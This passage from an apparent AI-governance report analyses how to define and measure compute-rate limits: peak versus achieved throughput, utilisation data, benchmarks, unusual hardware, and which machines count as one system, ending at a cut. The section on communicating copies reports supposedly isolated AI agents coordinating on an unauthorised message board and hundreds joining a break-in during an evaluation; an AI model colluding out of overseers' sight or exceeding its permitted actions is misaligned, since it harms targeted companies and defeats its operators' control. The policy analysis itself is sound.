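The last row comes from a test in which Pedersen and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100 and measured its clock speed a thousand times a second. The clock speed varied between 1,201 and 1,558 MHz as the chip managed its power and temperature, averaging 1,352 MHz. At that average, even a program that kept every tensor core busy would have reached only 74 percent of the rated speed.

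Power usually limits a chip's clock speed. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 SXM's maximum power as "up to 700W (configurable)", so an owner can set a lower limit and the chip will slow down to stay within it. Newer chips can slow down even at full power. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a stress test in which very large matrices pushed NVIDIA's B300 chips to their power limit. Their median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations per second.

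Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, can change these limits too. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference for engineers, cautions that specifications vary by product version, cloud provider and firmware. An owner could lower a chip's speed for an inspection and raise it afterward. To prevent this, a rule can define the peak by the highest clock speed the hardware supports, whatever the current settings. It should exclude disabled multiprocessors from the count only if nobody can turn them back on.

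### Why real programs get less

The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so to reach its FP16 peak it has to do

989 × 10^12 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 295 operations

on each byte it reads. If a program does fewer, the arithmetic units wait.

Engineers call this way of reasoning the roofline model. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide from the makers of a software library for AI, explains that arithmetic and data transfer can usually overlap, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two. In terms of speed,

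attainable rate = min(peak, memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

On a graph, the attainable rate rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then levels off at the peak, a shape that gives the roofline model its name.

Multiplying large matrices takes many operations for each byte moved. Two square matrices with N rows take 2N³ operations to multiply. In FP16, which uses two bytes per number, the chip has to move at least 6N² bytes to read both matrices and write the result. That comes to at most N/3 operations per byte. With N = 4,096 the ratio is 1,365, far above the 295 needed to reach the chip's peak, so arithmetic speed is the limit. With N = 128 the ratio is 43, and the chip can't exceed 15 percent of its peak.

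A chip achieves only a small fraction of its peak when it generates text for one user. For each word or piece of a word, it reads every weight in the model once and does one multiply-accumulate with it. In FP16 that is two operations for every two bytes, or one operation per byte. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to reach its peak, so it runs at 1/295 of that peak, or 0.34 percent. For a model with 20 billion weights, which take up 40 gigabytes, an H100 takes 11.9 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most 84 words or pieces of words a second for this user, and adding more multipliers would not raise that limit.

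Serving many users at once fixes part of the problem, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for everybody. With 295 users, the H100 would do 295 operations per byte and could in principle reach its peak. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes, puts the break-even number of users at about 300 times the ratio of the model's total weights to the weights it uses for each word. A model that uses an eighth of its weights for each word would need about 2,400 users. The estimate leaves out each user's stored conversation, which the chip also has to read and can't share between users.

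Theoretical peak is a poor guide to inference speed when two chips differ in memory. NVIDIA sold the H20, a weaker version of the H100, to China while American rules restricted the H100. In a paper calling for an end to those sales, the Institute for Progress (IFP) found that the H20 was slower than the H100 for training but 20 percent faster for inference. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export rules as a separate parameter.

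### How much of the peak people use

Most published utilisation figures for training are "model FLOPs utilisation" (MFU), in which an engineer works out from the network's design how many operations each training step needs, divides by the time the step took, and then divides by the combined peak of the chips. Another method reads counters on the chip. Pedersen and colleagues use

utilisation = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active × actual clock ÷ top clock.

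| Workload | Utilisation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Training on NVIDIA's internal clusters, average over two weeks | About 20% | MFU, for the fifth of jobs that reported it |
| 608 training jobs on H100s, August and September 2025 | 25.1% | MFU |
| The same 608 jobs | 25.0% | Chip counters |
| Training a video model on 256 GB200s | 26% | MFU |
| The same job | 34% | Chip counters |
| Reading users' questions (prefill), DeepSeek-R1 on Blackwell Ultra | A little over 10% | A competitor's calculation from published speeds |
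| Prefill, DeepSeek-R1 on Rubin, early results | About 2% | A competitor's calculation from published speeds |
| Writing text for one user in FP16 on an H100 | At most 0.34% | Roofline calculation |

The training figures all come from Pedersen and colleagues. They say that people consider 35 to 50 percent healthy. By that standard, much of the fleet they examined was running badly. Job size alone doesn't explain the low figures, since jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35 percent, while jobs on 512 chips averaged 24 percent and jobs on 5,888 chips averaged under 14 percent. These were research jobs from one company, and a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run has more reason to tune it.

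Tensordyne made the two prefill estimates in August 2026, using speeds published by the research firm SemiAnalysis and the cloud company CoreWeave. Tensordyne sells a rival chip and benefits if NVIDIA's chips look wasteful. The Rubin estimate is also for a new chip whose software will improve. But even if the true figures were three times as high, they would be at or below the usual range for training, even though arithmetic speed normally limits prefill.

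MFU can be far off when an engineer miscounts the operations. One job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54 percent, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, while the chip counters showed 26 percent. The model shrank its data before passing it to part of the network, but the software counted the operations as if the data were still full size. With the count corrected, MFU fell to 18 percent. Counters also read too high, though usually by much less. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and pad incomplete tiles with zeros, so the hardware does more operations than the program needs. In matrices with at least 4,096 rows and well-chosen dimensions, Pedersen and colleagues found 2 to 3 percent more operations on average and about 9 percent more at most.

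Utilisation also depends on which peak goes in the denominator, and many training runs now mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues handle this with an effective peak,

P = (F₁ + F₂ + …) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …),

where F₁ is the number of operations done in the first format and P₁ is the chip's peak in that format. If a GB200 does half its operations in FP16, at a peak of 2,500 trillion per second, and half in FP8, at 5,000 trillion, the effective peak is 3,333 trillion. On one run with 6,144 chips, the engineers sometimes switched from mixed formats to 16-bit only. Throughput per chip hardly changed, but utilisation rose because the peak in the denominator had fallen.

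Achieved throughput affects how long a compute-rate limit delays a training run. Scher and colleagues assumed 50 percent utilisation when they estimated that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 25 percent, the same chips would need four years. But a drafter shouldn't rely on the extra two years, because a violator restricted to sixteen chips has a strong incentive to tune the software carefully.

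### Tests of achieved throughput

A regulator who wanted to limit achieved throughput would need a standard test. The main candidates do quite different work.

| Test | What the machine does | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplies large matrices over and over | Operations per second |
| High-Performance Linpack (HPL) | Solves a huge set of linear equations in FP64 | Operations per second |
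| HPL-MxP | Solves such equations mostly in low precision, then refines the answer to FP64 accuracy | Operations per second |
| MLPerf Training | Trains a given model to a given quality | Minutes |
| MLPerf Inference | Answers a given set of requests with a given model | Requests or words per second |

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their score on HPL, a test that solves a system of n linear equations. This takes about ⅔n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time. H100 machines on the list score 55 to 59 trillion operations per second per chip, or 82 to 88 percent of the chip's FP64 tensor peak. HPL-MxP uses the same ⅔n³ count, although most of its operations use numbers with fewer bits, so its scores can be many times higher. It is closer to AI workloads than HPL is, but neither test runs a neural network.

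Plain matrix multiplication is the simplest test and the closest to the work AI chips mostly do. *Posts by Ben Sander* describes three ratings for AMD's chips. Peak FLOPs is the theoretical rate. Max-achievable FLOPs is the best sustained rate AMD finds across a range of matrix sizes. In October 2026 AMD added typical attained FLOPs, an average over a set of matrix sizes that it fixes before testing. Choosing the sizes in advance matters for a legal test because the tester could otherwise pick sizes that give the desired answer.

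MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by an industry consortium, is the only test in the table that runs actual AI models. Its results are in minutes or words, so a regulator would have to convert them into operations. The results also reflect a lot of tuning. According to an account of AMD's 2024 entry published by AIwire (2024), the engineers let the system process up to 2,048 requests at a time in one scenario to maximize its performance. As the roofline model predicts, the same hardware would have scored far lower handling one request at a time.

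Which of two chips is faster can depend on the test. The H100's theoretical peak FP64 tensor rate is 1.67 times the GB200's. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compared the two on code for physics simulations. In one of the code's matrix multiplications, both chips reached about 95 percent of what their FP64 units allow, which should put the H100 well ahead. In another part of the code, where arithmetic wasn't the limit, the H100 took 1.25 times as long as the GB200, which had 3.3 times the memory bandwidth.

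Problem size can also reverse a ranking. Intel's Gaudi 2 has an FP8 peak of 865 trillion operations per second, less than half the H100's 1,979 trillion. But *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that the Gaudi 2 was faster at multiplying matrices with about a thousand rows, because the H100 loses more of its speed on small matrices.

### Which figure a limit should use

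Achieved throughput is closer than theoretical peak to what people worry about, how much AI work a machine can do, but it depends on software as well as hardware. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) presents new matrix-multiplication code that ran roughly 5 to 17 percent faster on one version of the H100 than the alternatives it was tested against. If a limit applied to achieved throughput, a software update could put a lawful data centre over the limit without any new chips.

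Existing benchmarks also rely on the people running them wanting a high score. Under a legal limit they would want a low one, and slowing a computer down is easy. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics team that accidentally left a debugging option on. The option made 256 H100s spend most of their time checking messages to one another, and utilisation rose 2.5-fold when the team removed it. An owner could do the same on purpose, and some methods would be hard to spot, such as choosing matrix values that take longer to multiply. *Supercharging Olmo-core* found that the time for a matrix multiplication changed with the values in the matrices, even when nothing else did.

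Theoretical peak avoids these problems. A regulator can calculate it before a chip leaves the factory, and nobody can lower it by writing bad software. Understating it is also risky for the owner, because one test that runs faster than the declared peak proves the declaration false. Short tests are best for exposing an understated peak. *Joule is FLOP* found that a B200 going from idle to full load can draw about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds, before its power limit takes hold, and runs faster during that time.

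The main objection to theoretical peak is that it overstates the performance of some chips more than others. AMD makes a related point in its *System Speed-of-Light* documentation, warning that theoretical maximums based on the top clock speed may not be realistic for all workloads. A limit on peak alone would also encourage companies to buy chips like the H20, which has modest arithmetic throughput but fast memory.

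A drafter could deal with the H20 problem by adding a second limit on memory bandwidth, as IFP suggested for export controls. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for pausing large training runs, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) decided against using memory and interconnect measures as the main trigger because they considered them too complex and variable, though useful for secondary checks. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on measured memory traffic, which changes with every program. It applies less to rated bandwidth, which, like the peak, is a single number on the datasheet.

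Peak is therefore the better basis for the limit. Achieved throughput is still useful for catching false declarations and deciding how high to set the limit.

### Hardware that resists the count

The peak formula assumes a chip has a known number of multipliers, each doing a fixed number of operations per cycle. Some AI hardware fits this description poorly or not at all.

**Wafer-scale and dataflow chips.** Most chip makers cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one. Dataflow chips, such as SambaNova's, spread a program across the hardware so that each unit performs one step and passes its result to the next. Both kinds do ordinary additions and multiplications, so the definition of an operation doesn't change, and multiplying the number of working multiply-accumulate units by the clock speed still gives a peak. A rule for these machines should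 never use the number of chips to estimate computing power, since one Cerebras wafer does the work of many normal chips.

Cerebras and Groq chips are harder to compare with an H100 because they keep a model's weights in extremely fast memory on the chip itself. Groq's latest chip reads its memory at 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times the H100's rate. Such hardware can get much closer to its peak when generating text, so a limit on peak throughput would underrate it for inference. The drawback is the memory's small capacity. Tensordyne says that holding a model with 70 billion weights takes four racks of Cerebras hardware or nine of Groq's. Rated memory bandwidth would be a sensible second measure for these chips.

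**Models wired into silicon.** Taalas builds chips that can run only one model, because the weights are part of the circuit. Multiplying by a number that never changes doesn't require a general multiplier, and a designer can often replace it with a few additions or just some wiring. Counting the physical arithmetic units would therefore give a number far too low. An operation could instead mean one multiplication or addition that an ordinary chip would need in order to run the same model. The rate is then

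2 × weights used per word × words per second.

A chip with an 8-billion-weight model built into it that wrote 10,000 words a second would count as 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second. That is 16 percent of an H100's FP16 peak, although an H100 running the same model in FP16 could write at most about 210 words a second for one user. The chip with the built-in model can't train anything or run a different model, so a regulator could also approve the model once and then limit how many of these chips the maker produces.

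**Logarithmic arithmetic.** Tensordyne's chip stores numbers as powers of two, which turns multiplication into addition. To multiply 8 by 16, the chip adds the exponents 3 and 4 and gets 2^7, or 128. It converts the results back to ordinary numbers before adding them, since addition is difficult in logarithmic form. Strictly speaking, these aren't floating-point operations, so a company could argue that a limit on FLOP/s doesn't cover them. A limit on operations of any kind would cover them if it counted each multiplication by its result, regardless of how the circuit produced it.

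Tensordyne already rates its hardware this way. It advertises a rack of 288 chips at 608 × 10^15 "FP8 dense" operations per second, the same as 307 H100s. It also says that the rack uses less than 120 kilowatts, while 307 H100s at full power would draw 215 kilowatts for the chips alone. If these claims are true, an inspector who assumed the rack held H100s and estimated its speed from its electricity use would underestimate that speed by almost half.

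**Analogue and optical arithmetic.** An analogue chip can store each weight as the conductance of a component. It applies the inputs as voltages, each component passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. Optical chips do something similar with the brightness or phase of light. Neither kind of chip has multipliers to count, and both perform a whole grid of multiplications at once.

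The usable definition is again the digital equivalent. Each output is a sum of products, so the rate is

2 × inputs per output × outputs read per second.

An analogue grid with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, read ten million times a second, would do 2 × 10^13 operations per second, about 2 percent of an H100's FP16 rate. An inspector can check this figure by examining the converters that turn the grid's signals back into digital numbers, because their quantity and speed limit how many outputs the chip can deliver per second.

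Bit length is less clear, because analogue results contain noise, and a chip with 8-bit converters may be accurate to only 5 or 6 bits. A score like TPP would need a rule for which bit length to count. Using the converter's length is simpler and can't understate the chip's score, while using the measured accuracy would again give owners a reason to do badly on a test. Hawkins and Vuduc's proposal to measure information instead of operations would cover noisy hardware in principle, but a regulator would first have to agree with the chip's maker on how much noise there is.

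## Deciding which machines form one system

Suppose a firm has 80,000 H100s split evenly between two campuses. Each campus can do 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 8-bit precision, and together they can do 1.6 × 10^20. Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10^20 lies between those figures, so the firm would have had to report its machines only if both campuses counted as one system. A drafter has to say what makes machines one system, which could be a shared building, a fast link, shared memory, joint work on one task, a common owner or customer, or influence on the same output.

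### What could join machines together

A building is the easiest unit for an inspector to check, and until recently most large AI clusters fitted inside one. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware) reports that operators now join several sites because one site may lack the power, cooling or space for all the chips they want. Google designed its Virgo network to treat a whole campus as a single system. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial product that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, which is short compared with a training step that lasts several seconds.

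A test that treated each building as one system would count WhiteFibre's two data centres separately. It would also combine machines that share only an address, such as servers that two rival companies rent in the same hall.

A test based on link speed avoids both errors if the rival companies keep their networks apart. It works because chips in a conventional training run exchange results after every step and have to wait if the network is slow. The total bandwidth between two groups of chips, divided by the number of chips in the smaller group, is a better measure than the speed of each cable. Suppose one cable of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) joins two halls of 40,000 chips each. It provides only 0.01 Gbit/s per chip, but a threshold of 100 Gbit/s per cable would count the halls as one system. Fifty cables of 100 Gbit/s each would carry over twelve times as much, but the same threshold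 would count the halls separately because no single cable exceeds it.

Chips that can read one another's memory directly, such as the eight in a typical H100 server or the 72 in a GB200 rack, clearly belong to one system. But if shared memory were the only test, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in eight-chip servers would count as 12,500 separate systems. The technical note for Adjusted Peak Performance, the older American export score, avoids this by also grouping processors that have separate memories but work simultaneously through specially designed hardware.

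Grouping machines by joint work on one task fits the purpose of a safety limit more closely, and it applies at any link speed. But operators can change tasks within minutes. If a cluster ran a hundred small jobs on Monday and one large job on Tuesday, a rule based only on current use would count a hundred systems the first day and one the next. The test therefore has to be based on what the machines could do together. It also needs some boundary, since almost any two computers on the internet could cooperate.

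Grouping machines by common ownership stops a firm from evading a limit by splitting a cluster among subsidiaries, provided the rule looks at the ultimate parent. The November 2026 export rule looks at the ultimate parent of each customer. Its preamble, quoted in National Law Review, says this is meant to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". An ownership test misses independent companies that pool their machines, and it counts a cloud company's data centres worldwide as one system even if they never work together.

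Counting by customer instead would cover someone who rents 500 chips from each of four cloud companies, but each company sees only its own quarter of the total. Ansari notes that providers' records don't show a customer's total use across providers, and that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others.

The broadest test counts every machine that influences an output. Aguirre uses this test to define the inference compute rate. It covers every kind of cooperation, but it needs a limit on which influences count. For example, an AI's answer may depend on a web page, but few people would want to count the server that stored the page.

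### The definitions so far

Executive Order 14110 applied to machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s. "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C count as connected, even if no cable runs directly between them. Machines had to meet both conditions, so an owner could stay outside the rule by failing either one, and the firm with two campuses would have had nothing to report.

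In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. It dropped the single-data-centre condition and raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The most likely reason for the higher threshold is faster hardware. Servers with A100s, the generation before the H100, typically had network ports of 200 Gbit/s, compared with 400 Gbit/s for H100 servers.

The new bandwidth figure probably made little difference, because anyone who reached 10^20 operations per second in 2024 would almost certainly have used the faster ports. Dropping the building condition mattered more, since the rule could then cover two campuses with a fast link between them. President Trump revoked the order before the proposal became final.

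Export controls instead use volume to decide which machines form one system. BIS restricts exports for supercomputers in China, and its regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 × 10^15 operations per second in FP64, or 200 × 10^15 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a hall 24 metres long, 10 metres wide and 5 metres high. About 1,500 H100s reach the FP64 threshold if their tensor cores count.

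An inspector can measure a volume without knowing anything about the network, but the owner can get around a definition based on volume by spreading the chips out. If 1,500 H100s were spaced evenly through a hall with twice the specified volume, no part of the hall as large as the specified volume would contain enough of them to qualify. The longer cables would hardly slow the machine down.

The MIRI draft treaty uses the term "networked cluster" for chips that meet any one of three conditions:

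- They are physically co-located.
- The total bandwidth between separate servers is above 25 Gbit/s.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. Their examples of clusters above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents include one GB200 rack and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The three servers count as one cluster even if no cable connects them.

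The draft doesn't define "physically co-located", so three university departments that each keep a server in the same building might be operating an undeclared cluster without knowing it. It also doesn't say which servers to include in the bandwidth sum. If the sum includes everyone in a group, 26 hobbyists who each have one H100 and a 1 Gbit/s home connection would exceed both 25 Gbit/s and the limit of 16 chips.

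The November 2026 rule has no bandwidth threshold. It applies the limit of 12 million TPP to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", a term that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) places in § 744.24(d)(2) of the export regulations. According to the key part of the definition, quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres are linked if a network connects their facilities, whether physical or virtual, so that they can "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

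Digital links count as well as physical ones, so sites can form one system without a private cable between them. National Law Review estimates that three racks of NVIDIA's GB300 chips total about 11.7 million TPP and that a fourth would take a data centre over the threshold. A company that used two racks in Singapore and two in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers would be under the threshold at each site, but over it if the sites were linked.

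This wording fits cloud computing better than AI training. Cloud companies commonly move work between sites and keep copies of customers' data at more than one. A company that trained one model on two campuses could point to the "and" in the definition and argue that its sites share resources but don't replicate data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reasonably reply that each campus normally holds its own copy of the model. BIS also says in the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wants to restrict access "through connected cloud computing", which favours a broad reading.

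### Training over slow links

A bandwidth test assumes that large training runs need fast networks. In conventional training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups average the changes they have calculated for the weights. Google's Gemini Team (2023) reported training its largest model this way across several data centres, using the company's own fast network.

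DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets the groups exchange results far less often. Each group trains its copy of the model alone for many steps before the groups average their changes. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who introduced the method in 2023, had eight groups exchange results every 500 steps and got a model about as good as one trained conventionally, though their largest model had only 400 million weights.

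The average bandwidth that each site needs is roughly

bandwidth = N × b / (H × t),

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits sent for each weight, H is the number of steps between exchanges and t is the length of a step in seconds. Averaging among many sites can roughly double this figure.

The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes using the method at a larger scale, to train a model with 10 billion weights across three continents. The training used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s. The servers exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps, about every 38 minutes. By the formula, each site needed an average of 35 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Exchanging 32-bit numbers after every step would have required 400 times as much, about 14 Gbit/s.

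With only American servers, a typical exchange still took 103 seconds, leaving the chips idle about 4 percent of the time. Adding European servers raised the exchange time to 382 seconds and the idle time to 14 percent. With servers in Asia as well, the figures were 469 seconds and 17 percent. Connections between the American sites reached at most about 4 Gbit/s, less than a sixth of the MIRI threshold.

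Besides waiting time, another drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each operation. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles and colleagues (2025) studied this with models of up to 10 billion weights and found that DiLoCo's results improved relative to conventional training as models grew. If that trend continues, the loss in quality won't stop people from using the method for larger models.

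*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total was about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly half the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run, but only about 1/200 of Executive Order 14110's training threshold.

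These results make bandwidth a poor test of whether machines can train a model together. Lowering the bandwidth threshold wouldn't solve this, because many home internet connections are faster than 35 Mbit/s. The MIRI draft does prohibit such training through its condition on joint work. But each of INTELLECT-1's servers held eight H100s, half of what the draft lets someone keep without monitoring, so a regulator would have to discover that the servers were cooperating. The drafters expected sixteen H100s to need two years to reach the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP. Fourteen servers like INTELLECT-1's would reach it in about four months, assuming 50 percent utilisation in FP8 and a 17 percent loss from waiting.

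Scher and colleagues also limit the memory of an undeclared cluster because they anticipated distributed training. A site that trains its own full copy of a model has to fit the copy in memory, which becomes harder as models grow. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would also take about 200 undeclared groups of sixteen H100s, even with no time lost to waiting. By comparison, INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 servers running at once. Secret training on this scale would therefore be difficult to organise, though the network would not be the main obstacle.

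A bandwidth test is still useful because a regulator can assume that machines with fast links are able to work as one system, but slow links don't show that machines are unable to do so.

### Four cases under five definitions

The table shows whether the machines count as one system under each definition, regardless of their combined speed. In the two-campus case, the owner has a link of several thousand Gbit/s between the sites. In the last case, copies of one model run in different data centres connected only by the ordinary internet.

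| Case | Executive Order 14110 | September 2024 proposal | Export-control supercomputer | MIRI draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run on two campuses | No | Probably | No, but each campus may qualify alone | Yes | Probably |
| One training run over ordinary internet links | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| One cluster serving many unrelated customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if dense enough | Yes | Only the share that serves covered companies |
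| Thousands of copies exchanging messages | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The MIRI draft has the broadest definition because a group of machines needs to meet only one of its conditions. But it would also require monitoring of machines that never work on a shared task if they stood in one building and together exceeded the limit. That may be acceptable when the consequence is inspection. If a treaty banned systems above a certain speed, as Aguirre proposes, the same wording could make a data centre illegal because unrelated companies rented space in it.

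Unlike the others, the November rule measures a cluster with many customers by the access that covered companies receive from it, according to WilmerHale. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H100s, and three unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 each. Each company gets 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they get 23.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule doesn't make clear whether to combine separate customers.

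Counting three companies' computing power together makes sense if the aim is to limit how much of it reaches China. If the aim is to limit how powerful one AI system can be, companies that run separate models should count separately unless they work together.

The 50 percent test in BIS's older control, which Holland & Knight quote, produces other odd results because it depends on a customer's share of the data centre. A Chinese company that uses 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s exceeds 50 percent, but one that uses 700 of 2,000 does not, despite using almost twelve times as many chips. The second company is also just below the new 12 million TPP threshold.

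Shared use also raises a timing problem. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that customers may share computing resources and that work may move between connected sites. If a customer gets 1,000 H100s for twelve hours a day, it has 15.8 million TPP while its jobs run but only 7.9 million on average over the day. A compute-rate limit should use the higher figure because the customer's AI can run at that rate. The average matters for a limit on total computation.

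### Copies that communicate

An AI agent is a running copy of a model that can take actions, such as writing and running programs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

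No realistic bandwidth test would have counted these agents as one system. Even if each message or file had averaged a megabyte, sending all 70,000 over three days would have required only about 2 Mbit/s. The agents could cooperate by dividing up work and sharing what they found in ordinary text, without exchanging billions of weights.

Counting the agents wouldn't give the number of machines either, because one server can run many copies of a model at once, and a single copy of a large model may need several servers. If all 1,200 agents ran in one data centre, a test that treats each building as one system would count their hardware along with the hardware running every unrelated job on the site. If they ran in several data centres, the same test would split them into separate systems.

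The MIRI draft's condition that machines be "networked to perform workloads together" is harder to apply, because it could refer to the operator's purpose or to what the machines did. OpenAI's machines were on a network, but the company had intended the agents to work separately. A safety limit should go by what the machines did, since the agents were able to cooperate despite OpenAI's intention.

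That still leaves open which agents belong to the system. A regulator could count the 700 that took part in the attack or all 1,200, since an agent that stayed out may have posted something useful to the others. But if exchanging messages is enough to make agents part of one system, another company's hardware might have to be included because its agent answered a question on the board.

A simpler rule would group hardware by operator, counting together all the machines on which one developer runs copies of a model unless the developer can show that the copies cannot communicate. An assurance that they are isolated wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too. The rule would overcount by combining customers' unrelated work, such as two law firms using the same model to write contracts, so a drafter might restrict it to agents that the developer itself directs.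 It also wouldn't cover cooperation between agents from different developers.

### Stopping owners from splitting a system

Any definition of a single system gives owners a reason to rearrange their machines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might combine them, and whether to separate the hardware that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and the separation may be real, but a regulator needs a way to distinguish real separation from a change that exists only on paper.

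Under the MIRI draft, owners may keep small groups of chips outside monitored facilities only if they don't network them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training. Governments also may not break up an existing cluster to avoid declaring it. This rule matters most in the 120 days after the treaty takes effect, when an owner could otherwise divide 160 H100s among ten warehouses and declare none of them.

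Such rules work best when one owner controls all the machines. INTELLECT-1 used hardware from 30 independent providers, and a provider may not know what other machines a customer is using. The organiser of a training run does know, because the software has to contact every site. A limit could therefore require whoever runs a job across several sites to add up the machines and declare the total, while each hardware owner remains responsible for the machines in its own buildings. If the organiser didn't declare the run, a regulator would have to find it another way. Ansari reports that one such method, software that recognises AI training from power and network data, becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers.

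## Adding up the machines

Once a drafter has chosen a unit and decided which machines form one system, the arithmetic is short. The owner lists the chips by type, multiplies the number of each type by its rating and adds the results:

system rate = n₁ × R₁ + n₂ × R₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of chips of the first type and R₁ is the rating of one such chip. The regulator compares the total with the limit.

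Suppose a university keeps one server with eight H100s and two older servers with eight A100s each in the same room. Their combined FP16 rating is 8 × 989 + 16 × 312 = 12,904 trillion operations per second, or about 13 H100-equivalents. That is below the MIRI draft treaty's speed limit of 16.

A plain sum like this gives the same total whether the network between the servers is fast or slow. The United States once used a formula that took the network into account.

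### Discounting each added processor

From August 1991 to April 2006, the American export score for computers was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). It counted the fastest processor in full and only part of each additional one:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP₁ is the theoretical performance of the fastest processor, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the other processors are numbered in descending order of speed. Under the export regulations, the coefficient C was normally 0.75 for processors that shared a memory. For processors that only exchanged data over links, C decreased as the number of processors increased.

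| Place in the list | Coefficient with fast links |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1 |
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| 257th onward | 0.30 |

Slow links reduced the coefficient further. If a processor's links carried a total of S megabytes per second, the exporter multiplied the processor's coefficient by S/20, or left it unchanged if S was above 20.

Four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each have a plain sum of 4,000. With a shared memory, they would score 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250. With links of 5 megabytes per second instead, each coefficient after the first would be 0.75 × 5/20, or 0.1875, and the score would be about 1,560. The discount was heavy in a large machine even with fast links, and 1,024 processors counted as only 360.

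The discount had a sound basis. Processors that work on one problem have to wait for one another's results, so the thousandth usually adds less than the second. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives several reasons for abandoning CTP. It had come to overrate machines built from mass-market processors compared with specialised vector supercomputers. Calculating it sometimes required proprietary details of a computer's design, and even then experts had trouble agreeing on the answer. (Some of this difficulty probably came from the way CTP rated each processor, not from the discount.)

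Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which replaced CTP, is a weighted sum with no reduction for larger systems. The network determines which processors go into the sum. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's interpretation, exporters must add up all the processors on a proprietary high-performance network, but not those on industry-standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. A cluster on a standard network therefore scores the same as its fastest single server.

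In the guide's examples, a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 AMD Opteron processors scores 6.39 weighted teraflops. An Ethernet cluster of four-processor servers, with Opterons of the same speed, scores 0.00624 weighted teraflops however many servers it has. With 1,024 servers, the cluster would have as many processors as the Cray but only 1/1,024 of its score.

Many of today's AI clusters use InfiniBand or Ethernet. Under the 2006 reading, 100,000 H100s in eight-chip servers on either network would score about 161 weighted teraflops, the same as a single server, so the rule would be useless as a safety limit.

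### Why a plain sum works better for AI

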